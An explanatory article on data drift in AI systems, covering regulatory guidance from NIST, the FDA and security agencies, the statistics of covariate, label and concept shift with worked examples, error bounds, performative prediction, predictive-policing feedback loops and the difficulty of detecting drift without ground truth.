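# Data drift in AI systems: how changing data alters their behaviour, and why regulators treat it as a safety risk

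## What drift is and why it concerns regulators

Drift is any change over time in the data an AI system meets, or in the relation between those data and the correct answers, compared with the data the system learned from. It can make a system that was accurate at release inaccurate, even though nobody has changed its code. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the US Department of Commerce, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. In it, NIST warns that AI systems "may be trained on data that can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", and that such change can affect how a system functions and how far people can trust it "in ways that are hard to understand".

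### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as charging a higher rate for parcels over two kilos. To train a model, developers collect many past cases instead of writing rules. For a spam filter, these might be a hundred thousand emails that people have sorted into junk and genuine mail. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the human ones as often as possible. Because the filter is based on those emails, it will sort next year's mail poorly if that mail is too different.

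"Data that can change" refers to changes in distribution, meaning how often each kind of input and outcome occurs, rather than to differences between single records, which always exist. For example, junk may make up 10% of emails this year and 40% next year. Half of the junk may promise lottery winnings now, and hardly any of it later.

Such changes vary widely in how significant and how unexpected they are. Six security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the US National Security Agency, published *AI Data Security* in 2025. It says that drift usually begins with small, seemingly insignificant losses of performance, which can grow into large ones that are increasingly hard to correct. Its list of causes also includes abrupt changes. For example, an upstream data source may switch from miles to kilometres, which makes every distance figure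 the model receives about 60 per cent larger.

Functionality is whether the system does its job. Trustworthiness is broader, and NIST treats validity and reliability as its base. NIST's framework uses an international standard's definition of reliability, the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". Drift undermines reliability in this sense because the conditions change during the interval.

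The effects of drift are hard to understand for two reasons. A trained model may have billions of parameters, with no single line of code that a programmer could identify as the mistake. The people who run it may also lack ground truth, the actual outcomes they need to check its predictions. A spam filter's ground truth arrives within minutes, when a user moves a message out of the junk folder. A bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default may wait years to learn whether the predictions were right, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have defaulted.

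NIST returns to the subject in Appendix B of the framework, a list of fourteen risks that are new or greater in AI than in traditional software. The first entry includes the warning that ground truth may not exist or not be available. Three others bear directly on changing data:

- Changes during training, whether anyone intended them or not, "may fundamentally alter AI system performance".
- The data sets used for training may lose touch with their original context, or become "stale or outdated" relative to the setting in which the system works.
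- AI systems may need more frequent maintenance, and more triggers for corrective maintenance, because of "data, model, or concept drift".

The entries in the appendix describe what may happen, but give no figures on how often it happens or how bad the results are. The framework's recommended actions on testing and monitoring are based on the same general reasoning.

### Two ways for the data to change

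The NIST sentence can mean two things, and Appendix B covers both. One is that the world changes while the training data stays fixed. This happens with a locked model, whose parameters do not change after release unless the developer issues an update. Suppose a company installs a locked spam filter in January. By summer, spammers have learned to write like colleagues, and their messages get through because the filter still treats every message exactly as it would have in January.

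The other meaning is that the training data change when the developer updates the model, either by retraining (fitting it again on newer or different data) or by fine-tuning (training it further on a smaller, usually specialised set). Suppose the company now retrains its filter every month on the messages that staff report as junk. Some staff start reporting newsletters they are tired of reading. After the next update, the filter blocks those newsletters for everyone, including the people who rely on them, even though the incoming mail has not changed.

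Developers often retrain a stale model to keep up with a changing world, but the new training data may alter its behaviour in other ways. The security agencies therefore want organisations to verify and validate a model again each time new data or user feedback enters it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) includes this point in its edition of the guidance.

The word "locked" needs some care with language models, the systems behind chatbots. The law firm Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019), a summary of proposals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not learn from use. Many chatbots don't meet the first condition, because they pick their words partly at random. A language model with frozen parameters can therefore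 answer the same question in two ways, so some variation in its output is not a sign of drift.

Statisticians classify drift by what has changed. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the correct answer for any given input stays the same, as when a firm that used to receive only English mail begins to receive Spanish. Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs while the typical inputs for each outcome stay the same, as when junk rises from a tenth of all mail to half but looks the same as before. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, as when the firm drops a supplier and that supplier's offers, though worded the same, become junk.

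Official documents use these terms more loosely. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI in medical devices, the FDA treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as interchangeable names. The security agencies define data drift as a change in the input data, yet one of the causes they list is a change in how inputs and outputs are related. Their example is a merger, after which staff open files they never used to open and an AI system mistakes this for a security threat. That is at least partly concept drift, because behaviour that once deserved an alarm is now routine. The distinction matters in practice because a company that watches only its incoming data would notice the Spanish mail but have no reason to notice the dropped supplier.

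### What NIST can and cannot require

NIST is a "non-regulatory federal agency", as the law firm Goodwin Procter puts it in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026). It does not license or punish anyone, and its framework is voluntary by its own terms. Its influence comes from the organisations that choose to adopt the framework and the bodies that build on it. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes one such adaptation, an optional version for banks and insurers from a Treasury-led partnership. NIST is now revising the text. According to the notice above its online *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House has told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These removals do not affect the sentence on changing data.

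Newer federal documents may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs agencies to make this change. The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full, gives the new term the same scope as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence and leaves earlier documents unchanged, so NIST's 2023 framework still uses "AI". A more recent NIST report, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, describes how methods for conventional software may break down "when applied to SI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that usage remains mixed on the websites of several departments. The federal term can cover a spam filter, whereas the technology industry generally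 reserves "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

### Why regulators treat drift as a safety matter

Agencies that can keep a product off the market, of which the FDA is the clearest case, usually use that power once, before release. Covington noted in 2019 that the FDA was used to products that are static when it reviews them, and that its medical device rules were not designed for algorithms that keep learning. A good test result applies to a particular model and a particular body of data, so it becomes weaker evidence if either changes.

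The FDA first saw the problem in models that keep learning after release. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency wrote that such a model may give a different output from the one it originally cleared for the same inputs. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* uses the term "update problem" for the question of whether a regulator should permit only the version it examined or a product that keeps adapting. This question does not typically arise for drugs and ordinary devices. Locking the model settles it, but the model's parameters then stay fixed while the world changes.

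The FDA's 2025 request for comment discusses that second difficulty. The agency observed that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Changes in clinical practice, the patient population, the incoming data or a hospital's infrastructure can degrade performance. On a page about its own research, the FDA more bluntly describes machine-learning algorithms as "known to decay in performance over time". The request sought views and proposed no rules.

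NIST staff reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and focuses mainly on generative AI. They write that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for what happens in real use.

The contrast with ordinary software is part of the argument, but it is easy to overstate because some ordinary programs also fail when conditions change. A program that adds up doses gives the right total for any patient, in any hospital or decade, but a payroll program goes wrong when the tax rate changes. The government announces the new rate, though, and a programmer can find the old one in the code and replace it. A trained model depends on its surroundings in thousands of small ways that nobody wrote down, so nobody knows which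 changes to watch for. NIST's Appendix B describes the risks it lists as "new or increased", which allows for older software having some of them too.

Because drift can go unnoticed, it can harm many people before anyone thinks to look for it. Suppose a hospital buys new scanners, and a model that sorts X-rays by urgency begins to rank some tumours too low. It still ranks every image, and the rankings look like last month's. The radiologists have little reason to doubt them, and the missed cases come to light only when patients return with symptoms. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's chapter on measuring risk, NIST notes that some risks are latent at one time and grow later, and that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings. The security agencies single out health care as a field where operators must detect drift before it reaches patients.

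### The case that this is ordinary quality control

Many engineers and manufacturers don't think drift needs a separate category of safety risk. Machines wear, suppliers change their materials, and competent firms check their output and correct it. The security agencies themselves call degradation from drift "a natural and expected occurrence" and recommend regular updates. Software companies were monitoring their products after release long before current AI systems existed. Rao and colleagues date the convergence on such practices to about 2008, and similar routines for machine learning followed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry literature, found that technical aspects such as performance and drift receive far more attention, and have more mature monitoring tools, than aspects of "responsible" machine learning.

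MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, a trade group for medical device makers, told the FDA in reply to its 2025 request that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for validating designs and monitoring products on the market. AdvaMed warned that duplicative requirements could harm patient safety and innovation, and that no single approach to monitoring would suit all devices. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* records the same position. AdvaMed's members would bear the cost of new rules, but that does not make their argument wrong. If firms must already find and fix defects whatever their cause, a separate duty to address drift may add little except paperwork.

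Drift can resemble sabotage, a complication that factories seldom face. An attacker may corrupt a model's data on purpose, which is known as poisoning. The security agencies offer a rule of thumb that slow change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. Their own example of miles and kilometres doesn't fit the rule, because the change is sudden but not malicious. A quality team and a security team could therefore both have good grounds for thinking the same alarm was theirs to handle.

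The stronger reply to the quality-control view is that a model's errors can be hard to measure promptly. A factory can measure a bolt the same afternoon. User complaints give the operator of a spam filter a check that is nearly as good, so the quality-control view is hard to fault there. But a bank has to wait to see whether its loans are repaid, and a hospital may learn only months later that its model missed a tumour. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and the lack of good ground-truth data among the barriers to monitoring, though they rely on reports from practitioners and researchers, not a count of failures. Where the true outcome comes late or never, a firm can follow all its existing procedures while the model's errors rise.

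## Theory: how changed data changes a system's errors

A model's error rate is an average over the cases it meets, so it can rise while the model itself stays exactly the same. Statisticians describe the cases with a joint distribution, P(X,Y), which gives the probability that input X and outcome Y occur together. For a spam filter, X is the text of an email and Y is either "junk" or "genuine". There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

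P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of email arrives, and P(Y|X) is the chance that an email with a given text is junk. P(Y) is the share of junk in all mail, and P(X|Y) is what junk, or genuine mail, typically looks like. Each kind of drift corresponds to a different factor that moves:

- Covariate shift: P(X) moves and P(Y|X) stays.
- Label shift: P(Y) moves and P(X|Y) stays.
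- Concept drift: P(Y|X) moves, and in the strict definition P(X) stays.

Which split to use depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). In credit-card fraud, their example, the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so P(X) P(Y|X) is the natural form. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so P(Y) P(X|Y) fits better. The distinction matters in practice because a rise in P(Y) usually raises P(Y|X) too. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which becomes a much stronger sign of pneumonia during an epidemic, although pneumonia looks the same in each patient as it did before. A hospital that mistook the epidemic for covariate shift would leave its model's probabilities unchanged,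 and they would be too low.

The terms are easy to misapply. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper with two inconsistent definitions of covariate shift, and one of their own examples misuses the term. They draw two classes as bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, move the right-hand curve to 0.5, and call this covariate shift. But an input of 0 is now more likely to belong to the right-hand class than it was before, so P(Y|X) has changed. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y).

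The two surveys also disagree about how often several factors change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues left out such mixed changes because they considered them rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Lu and colleagues wrote that they occur in many real applications. For example, a firm that starts trading in Spain and drops a British supplier in the same month would face a mixed change.

### Three worked cases

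Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2% of English emails and 20% of Spanish ones. If 90% of the mail is English and the rest is Spanish, the total error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If the mix moves to half and half, the total becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. The error almost triples, although the filter treats every email as it did before and the same emails still count as spam. This is called covariate shift, and it can also reduce the error. If English mail rose to 99%, the error would fall to about 2.2%, so the size of a change in the inputs does not measure the harm.

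Training is part of the reason the filter is so poor at Spanish. When nine emails in ten are English, an algorithm that minimises average error gives English nine times the influence of Spanish. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed a remedy that weights each training example by how common its kind is in the new data relative to the old. Here each Spanish email would count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each English one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. With large samples, this weighting is the best choice when the model's form is too simple to capture the true relationship, but ordinary unweighted training is best when the form is right. A filter limited to one crude rule must compromise between the languages, and the weights shift that compromise towards Spanish. A filter that can hold a correct rule for each language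 doesn't need to compromise.

Some researchers call covariate shift "virtual" drift because the true dividing line between the classes does not move. The name can mislead because, as *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts* (2021) points out, the line the model has learned may still become unsuitable, depending on the algorithm and the model.

As an example of label shift, suppose a hospital model flags 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If 10% of 1,000 patients are ill, the model flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of its alarms are true. If the prevalence then falls to 2%, it flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and the share of true alarms drops to 18 in 116, about 15.5%. Doctors who had learned to act on every alarm would now be wrong about five times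 out of six. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed model under label shift, because the model sees the same kinds of ill patients and the same kinds of healthy ones.

The opposite change makes a model too reluctant to flag cases. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Because it learned from data in which pneumonia was rare, it probably underestimates the risk in doubtful cases, so the real rate may be higher.

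A hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct each predicted probability by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. In the example where prevalence fell, a score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The ratio is (2/98) ÷ (10/90), or about 0.18, so the corrected score is 15.5%. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, without any new diagnoses, provided the change is label shift. They add that correction is impossible without some assumption about how the data have changed.

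In an example of concept drift, a bank's model approves everyone who earns at least £30,000, because in the training data those people repaid and everyone else defaulted. Rents then rise, and borrowers need £36,000 to keep up their payments. If applicants' incomes are spread evenly from £20,000 to £60,000, 15% of applicants earn between £30,000 and £36,000. The model approves all of them and they all default, so its error rate rises from zero to 15%. The same rise in rents would cause more errors in a town where most incomes are just above £30,000, because more applicants would fall between the two cut-offs. The applicants' incomes and the approval rate don't change, so, as with the dropped supplier, monitoring the incoming data would not reveal the problem.

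Concept drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Lu and colleagues distinguish sudden, gradual and incremental drift, where the aim is to recover accuracy quickly, from recurring drift, where the aim is to find the old pattern that fits again. A shop whose customers behave differently every December may do better to reuse last December's model than to train a new one.

### Steady accuracy, worse decisions

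In the hospital example, overall accuracy is 90% both before and after the change, because the model is right about nine in ten ill patients and nine in ten healthy ones, whatever their proportions. A manager who monitored only accuracy would see no change, even though the alarms had become much less reliable.

Data drift can break a model's calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the event happens, for particular groups even when the model remains calibrated overall. Suppose a lender serves two towns with equal numbers of borrowers, and its model correctly gives every borrower a 20% risk of default. A large employer then moves from one town to the other. Defaults rise to 30% in the town it left and fall to 10% in the town it joined. The average is still 20%, so the model remains calibrated overall. Its error rate on yes-or-no forecasts doesn't change either,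 because it predicts that everyone will repay and is wrong about 20% of borrowers both before and after the move. But the lender now charges borrowers in the town that gained the employer interest for twice the risk they pose, and undercharges those in the other town.

Data drift can also make a system less fair between groups by one measure but not by another. If the prevalence of the disease fell from 10% to 2% among women only, the hospital model would still have the same sensitivity and specificity for women and men, so an auditor who compared only those rates would find no problem. But its alarms would be correct 50% of the time for men and 15.5% of the time for women.

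The spam filter has the reverse pattern. Its total error almost tripled, although a Spanish email was no more likely to be misclassified than before. The error rates for the two languages had always differed, but the difference had little effect on the average while Spanish mail was rare. Determining whether a particular group is worse off therefore requires error and calibration figures for each group, not just an average.

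There is little evidence from real systems on this point. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students have learned, cites research by Deho and colleagues that links concept drift in education models to algorithmic bias. The arithmetic shows that drift can open such gaps, but not how often it does.

### Why flexible models can fail abruptly

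The worked cases treat the error on each kind of input as known and fixed. For a large neural network, that assumption only makes sense for inputs like those in its training data. Many different rules can fit the same training examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs, and the training data doesn't determine which rule the network learns.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many failures of deep learning come from shortcuts, which are superficial cues that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. The standard example, repeated in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), is a network whose training images show cows only in pastures and which fails to recognise a cow on a beach. That paper links such behaviour to a "simplicity bias" in the usual training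 method, which favours simple cues. Grass is an easy cue to learn, and so is surface texture, which image networks tend to rely on more than overall shape.

The cow on the beach is covariate shift, because the photograph is new but its correct label is still "cow". If the network responds only to the background, however, its effective input is grass or sand, and the chance that a photograph with sand contains a cow has changed. For that network, the shift is as damaging as concept drift, so a change that would not confuse a person can make a reliable model useless.

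*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested a system that turns camera images and a written command into robot movements. In simulation, the researchers linked groups of tasks to particular camera views during training and then swapped the views. After the swap, the standard model never completed the task it was given. It often carried out a task linked to that view in training instead, and it scored 0.73 on the paper's measure of reliance on this shortcut. The researchers created the correlation deliberately, so the experiment shows the effect of a strong shortcut but not how common strong shortcuts are.

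Ordinary testing before release can miss the problem. Developers usually hold back part of their data as a test set, and because that set comes from the same source, its cows also stand on grass and the shortcut still works.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of neural network, the ReLU network, almost always reports high confidence on inputs far enough from its training data. The output of a ReLU network forms a surface made of flat pieces joined at creases. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) restates the key step in the proof, which is that an input scaled up far enough stays on a single flat piece. On that piece, the scores for each class and the gap between them grow in proportion to the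 distance. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities converts a gap of 0.5 between two classes into 62% confidence, and a gap of 5 into more than 99%. A laboratory that began to report a blood value in units a thousand times smaller would produce this kind of input, because its numbers would be a thousand times larger.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. For images, Hein and colleagues offer a training method that lowers confidence far from the data while keeping the error on the original task about the same. The later paper adds an extra class whose score is the highest far from the data. Neither method addresses shortcuts, which may be present in inputs that look ordinary. For example, a network that relies on grass to recognise cows will report a cow with high confidence in a photograph of an empty meadow, because the meadow resembles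 the training photographs. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) makes this point about detectors that depend on a model's confidence, and extends the concern to false statements by language models.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that existing methods for removing shortcuts often reduce a model's accuracy on familiar data and still fail to make it learn the feature that matters. The paper proposes modelling P(X|Y), what each class looks like as a whole, instead of only the boundary between classes. Relying on grass alone is then less useful, because the model has to represent the entire photograph.

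### A bound on the error, and its limits

Regulators would like a guarantee that a model's error on new data will stay below some figure. The best-known theorem of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write e_S(h) for the error of model h on the old data (the "source") and e_T(h) for its error on the new data (the "target"). Then, for every model h in a chosen family H:

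e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The middle term, ½ d(S,T), measures how far the inputs have moved. The rate at which two models in the family disagree with each other may differ between the old data and the new, and this term is the largest such difference over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the old and new data that any single model in the family can achieve, so it is small if one model could do well on both.

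The proof compares h with the ideal model, which is the model that achieves λ. On the new data, h's error rate is at most the rate at which it disagrees with the ideal model plus the ideal model's own error rate. That rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S,T) higher on the new data than on the old. On the old data, the two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

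If the family contains every possible income cut-off, the theorem's bound for the bank example is 15%, which equals the true error. The old error is zero, and so is the distance, because the applicants have not changed. For any cut-off between £30,000 and £36,000, the errors on the old and new data add up to 15%, so λ is 15%. On the day the rents rose, the bank could compute the old error and the distance, and both would be zero, but it could not compute λ without knowing the new cut-off.

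Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires correct answers for the new data. Someone who had enough of those could train a new model instead. In their experiments, which sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, they treated λ as negligible, which amounts to assuming that there is no serious concept drift. That was reasonable for these reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a kettle.

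The distance between the old and new data is also a problem, because no efficient method is known for computing it exactly for the simple linear models in the study. The researchers instead trained a classifier to tell old reviews from new ones and used its success as an approximation. This method can underestimate the distance but not overestimate it, so it cannot guarantee a limit on the error. Even so, the estimate for books and DVDs compared with clothing was well above one half, which put the error bound above 50%, too high to be useful for a yes-or-no question.

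A further term, omitted above, accounts for having only a sample of the inputs. It is 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where v measures the complexity of the model family, m is the number of examples from each source and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With the study's v of 1,601, 5,000 reviews of each kind and δ at 5%, the term is about 9.7, or 970 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing at that sample size. Bringing the term under ten percentage points would take roughly a hundred million reviews of each kind. Large neural networks are far more complex than the model family in the study.

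The theorem can still help rank new settings by risk, because the approximate distance correlated well with the loss from training on one product and testing on another.

Newer theory fixes some of these problems. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that a later version of the bound, which replaces λ with an explicit measure of concept drift, fails when the new data include inputs that never occurred in the old. If a firm had never received Spanish mail, nothing determines which Spanish emails used to count as junk, so the measure could take any value for them. Chen and Xia instead pair each old case with nearby new ones, matching the two distributions so that the total distance between paired cases is as small as possible, and compare the answers within pairs. Their bound covers more kinds of task, and they provide a method for estimating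 it from samples. The samples need correct answers from both periods, however, so the bank must still wait for its loans to mature.

### When a model changes its own data

In the cases so far, the data would have changed whether or not anyone used the model, but using a model can also change the data. For example, if a bank's model gives an applicant a high risk of default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and describe their effect with a distribution map, D(θ), which is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that arises when people act on a model with parameters θ. Performative predictions can cause covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

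The usual response is to retrain. In this formalism, each new model is the one that fits best on the data produced by the last:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their formula also applies to the bank. Suppose 70% of applicants with a weak credit record would default if the bank treated everyone alike, and each percentage point of forecast above 50% raises the true rate by 0.2 points through higher interest. A model fitted to the original data forecasts 70%, and the default rate becomes 74%. The bank retrains and forecasts 74%, and the default rate rises to 74.8%. The next two rounds give 74.96% and 74.99%, and the rate settles at 75%.

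The forecast is then correct, but only under conditions it helped to create, in which more of these borrowers default. A stable model is also not the same as the model with the lowest possible error. In the same example, the model with the smallest average squared error forecasts 83%, which pushes the actual default rate to about 77%. Overstating the risk lowers this model's error because it makes default more likely, and outcomes are easier to predict the closer they are to certain. A bank that judged its models only by their error would have a reason to prefer it.

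Retraining doesn't always settle, but the main theorem guarantees that it does if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is how far the data move for a given change in the parameters. γ and β describe the loss function, the formula that scores errors in training. γ is the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change when the parameters or data change. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the current model and the stable one by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. In the bank example, the gap shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1, then 0.2, then 0.04.

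If people respond too strongly, the models may cycle forever. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0. A navigation app could behave this way if drivers always filled a road forecast to be clear and always avoided one forecast to be jammed. Perdomo and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if the loss function lacks either the curvature or the smoothness that the theorem requires. Deep neural networks generally have loss functions without this curvature, so the guarantee does not extend to these networks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the practical result as a loop in which the operator keeps retraining, meets the same problem each time, and is always using a suboptimal model.

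The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is used. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) drops that assumption and lets the population's response depend on its current state. Its framework covers groups that acquire information and resources at different speeds. For example, applicants who can pay for advice may learn quickly what a new lending model rewards while others are still responding to the previous one, so each update could favour the same people.

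A model can also distort its data without changing the world, because its decisions can determine what gets recorded. A bank that rejects loan applicants, for example, never learns whether they would have repaid. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the same effect in software that sends police to areas where past records show the most crime.

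"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models police records as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When the two areas have identical crime rates, the long-run proportion of colours is random rather than even, and depends on the starting balls and on early draws and discoveries. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of patrols sent to the second area approaches 100% with probability 1.

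That last result holds in the limit, which can take a very long time to reach. If patrols start evenly split between areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second area would receive nine patrols in ten only after tens of billions of recorded crimes. The shift is much faster when the difference in crime is larger and records are gradually dropped. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The neighbourhood with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but when the only data were crimes that patrols discovered, the urn converged on sending every patrol there.

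Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop, because those records do not depend on where the police are. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the paper's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, an error of three percentage points instead of 43. The harm from feedback therefore depends heavily on how much of the training data the system itself generates.

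Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that does not change the software. Before retraining, the police discard a share of the crimes discovered in each area equal to that area's share of patrols, so an area that gets 90% of patrols has 90% of its discovered crimes discarded. In 300 simulated years of PredPol, a commercial system, the uncorrected forecasts swung widely and did not converge on the true ratio, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it. The simulations assume that both discovered and reported crimes track the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that considerable evidence shows crime reporting is skewed by area and by type of crime, and that their correction may not work without this assumption.

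## Why drift is hard to detect: theory and tests of detectors

An operator can correct for drift only after noticing it, and some drift changes nothing the operator can measure at the time. Suppose a model receives one number per case, and the numbers fall evenly between 0 and 1. In the training data the correct answer is "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below it, and the model has learned that rule. The true cut-off then moves to 0.7. The model still answers "yes" to everything above 0.5, so it is now wrong about every case between 0.5 and 0.7, which is 20% of all cases. But the numbers still fall evenly between 0 and 1, and the model still answers "yes" half the time with the same confidence, so its logs from before and after the change would look alike.

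Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no analysis of the inputs can solve this problem in general. Even if an analyst knows everything about the old data, including the correct answers, and everything about the new inputs, they can work out the accuracy of any given model on the new data only if some assumption about the change fixes P(Y|X), the chance of each answer for a given input. In the example, the old data and the new inputs fit a cut-off of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.3 equally well, so the error could be zero or 20%.

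With the right assumption about how the data changed, a model's error can be estimated, but the inputs alone can't show which assumption is right. Suppose a hospital model flags every patient who coughs. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Ninety of them cough, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so the model is wrong about 10% of patients. Some months later, half of all patients cough. The cause may be an epidemic (label shift). If half of all patients now have the disease, and the ill and the healthy each cough as often as before, the error is still 10%. Or a nearby clinic may have closed and sent its coughing patients to the hospital (covariate shift). If half of the coughing patients still have the disease, and the rate among the others is unchanged, the error rises to about 26%. The hospital's records of coughs and alarms would be the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues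 give a version with two bell curves, and prove that the two assumptions always give different error estimates.

Their own estimator uses the model's confidence. If the model is right about 92% of the validation data, the method finds the confidence level that 92% of those cases exceed, say 0.7. If only 85% of new cases exceed 0.7, it estimates the new accuracy as 85%. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the example of the moving cut-off, however, the model's confidence stays the same, so the estimate would stay at 100% when the true accuracy was 80%.

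Garg and colleagues acknowledge that every such method must fail on some kinds of shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without ground truth commonly assume that P(Y|X) is unchanged, in other words that there is no concept drift. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a detector that estimates the model's error and raises an alarm only if the estimate rises. This avoids alarms about harmless changes, but an estimator fitted before the cut-off moved would still put the error at zero.

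### Late, missing and distorted ground truth

Checking predictions against outcomes avoids these assumptions, but the outcomes can take a long time to arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud, because disputes must first be resolved, and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. How much the delay matters depends on the speed of the drift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the time the drift takes to complete. At a ratio of 0.25, the outcome arrives while the old pattern still holds, but at a ratio of 2 the pattern has already disappeared. A lender that retrained on the latest outcomes would then be fitting its model to outdated economic conditions.

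Other outcomes never arrive because the model's decisions prevent them. Suppose a bank's model rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants. Of the 800 it accepts, 40 default, and of the 200 it rejects, 80 would have repaid, so the model is wrong about 120 people, or 12%. Conditions then improve for the rejected group, and 160 of the 200 would now repay. The model's error rises to 20%, but the bank still records 40 defaults in 800 loans.

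*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains when missing outcomes cause this distortion. The error estimate may be biased as well as out of date if the model's decision or the outcome itself affects how late outcomes arrive or which ones arrive. Otherwise, the estimate is only out of date. One remedy is a random audit. The bank could lend to 20 of the 200 rejected applicants, chosen at random, and about 16 of them would repay where it expected 8. It would have to accept some defaults to get this information.

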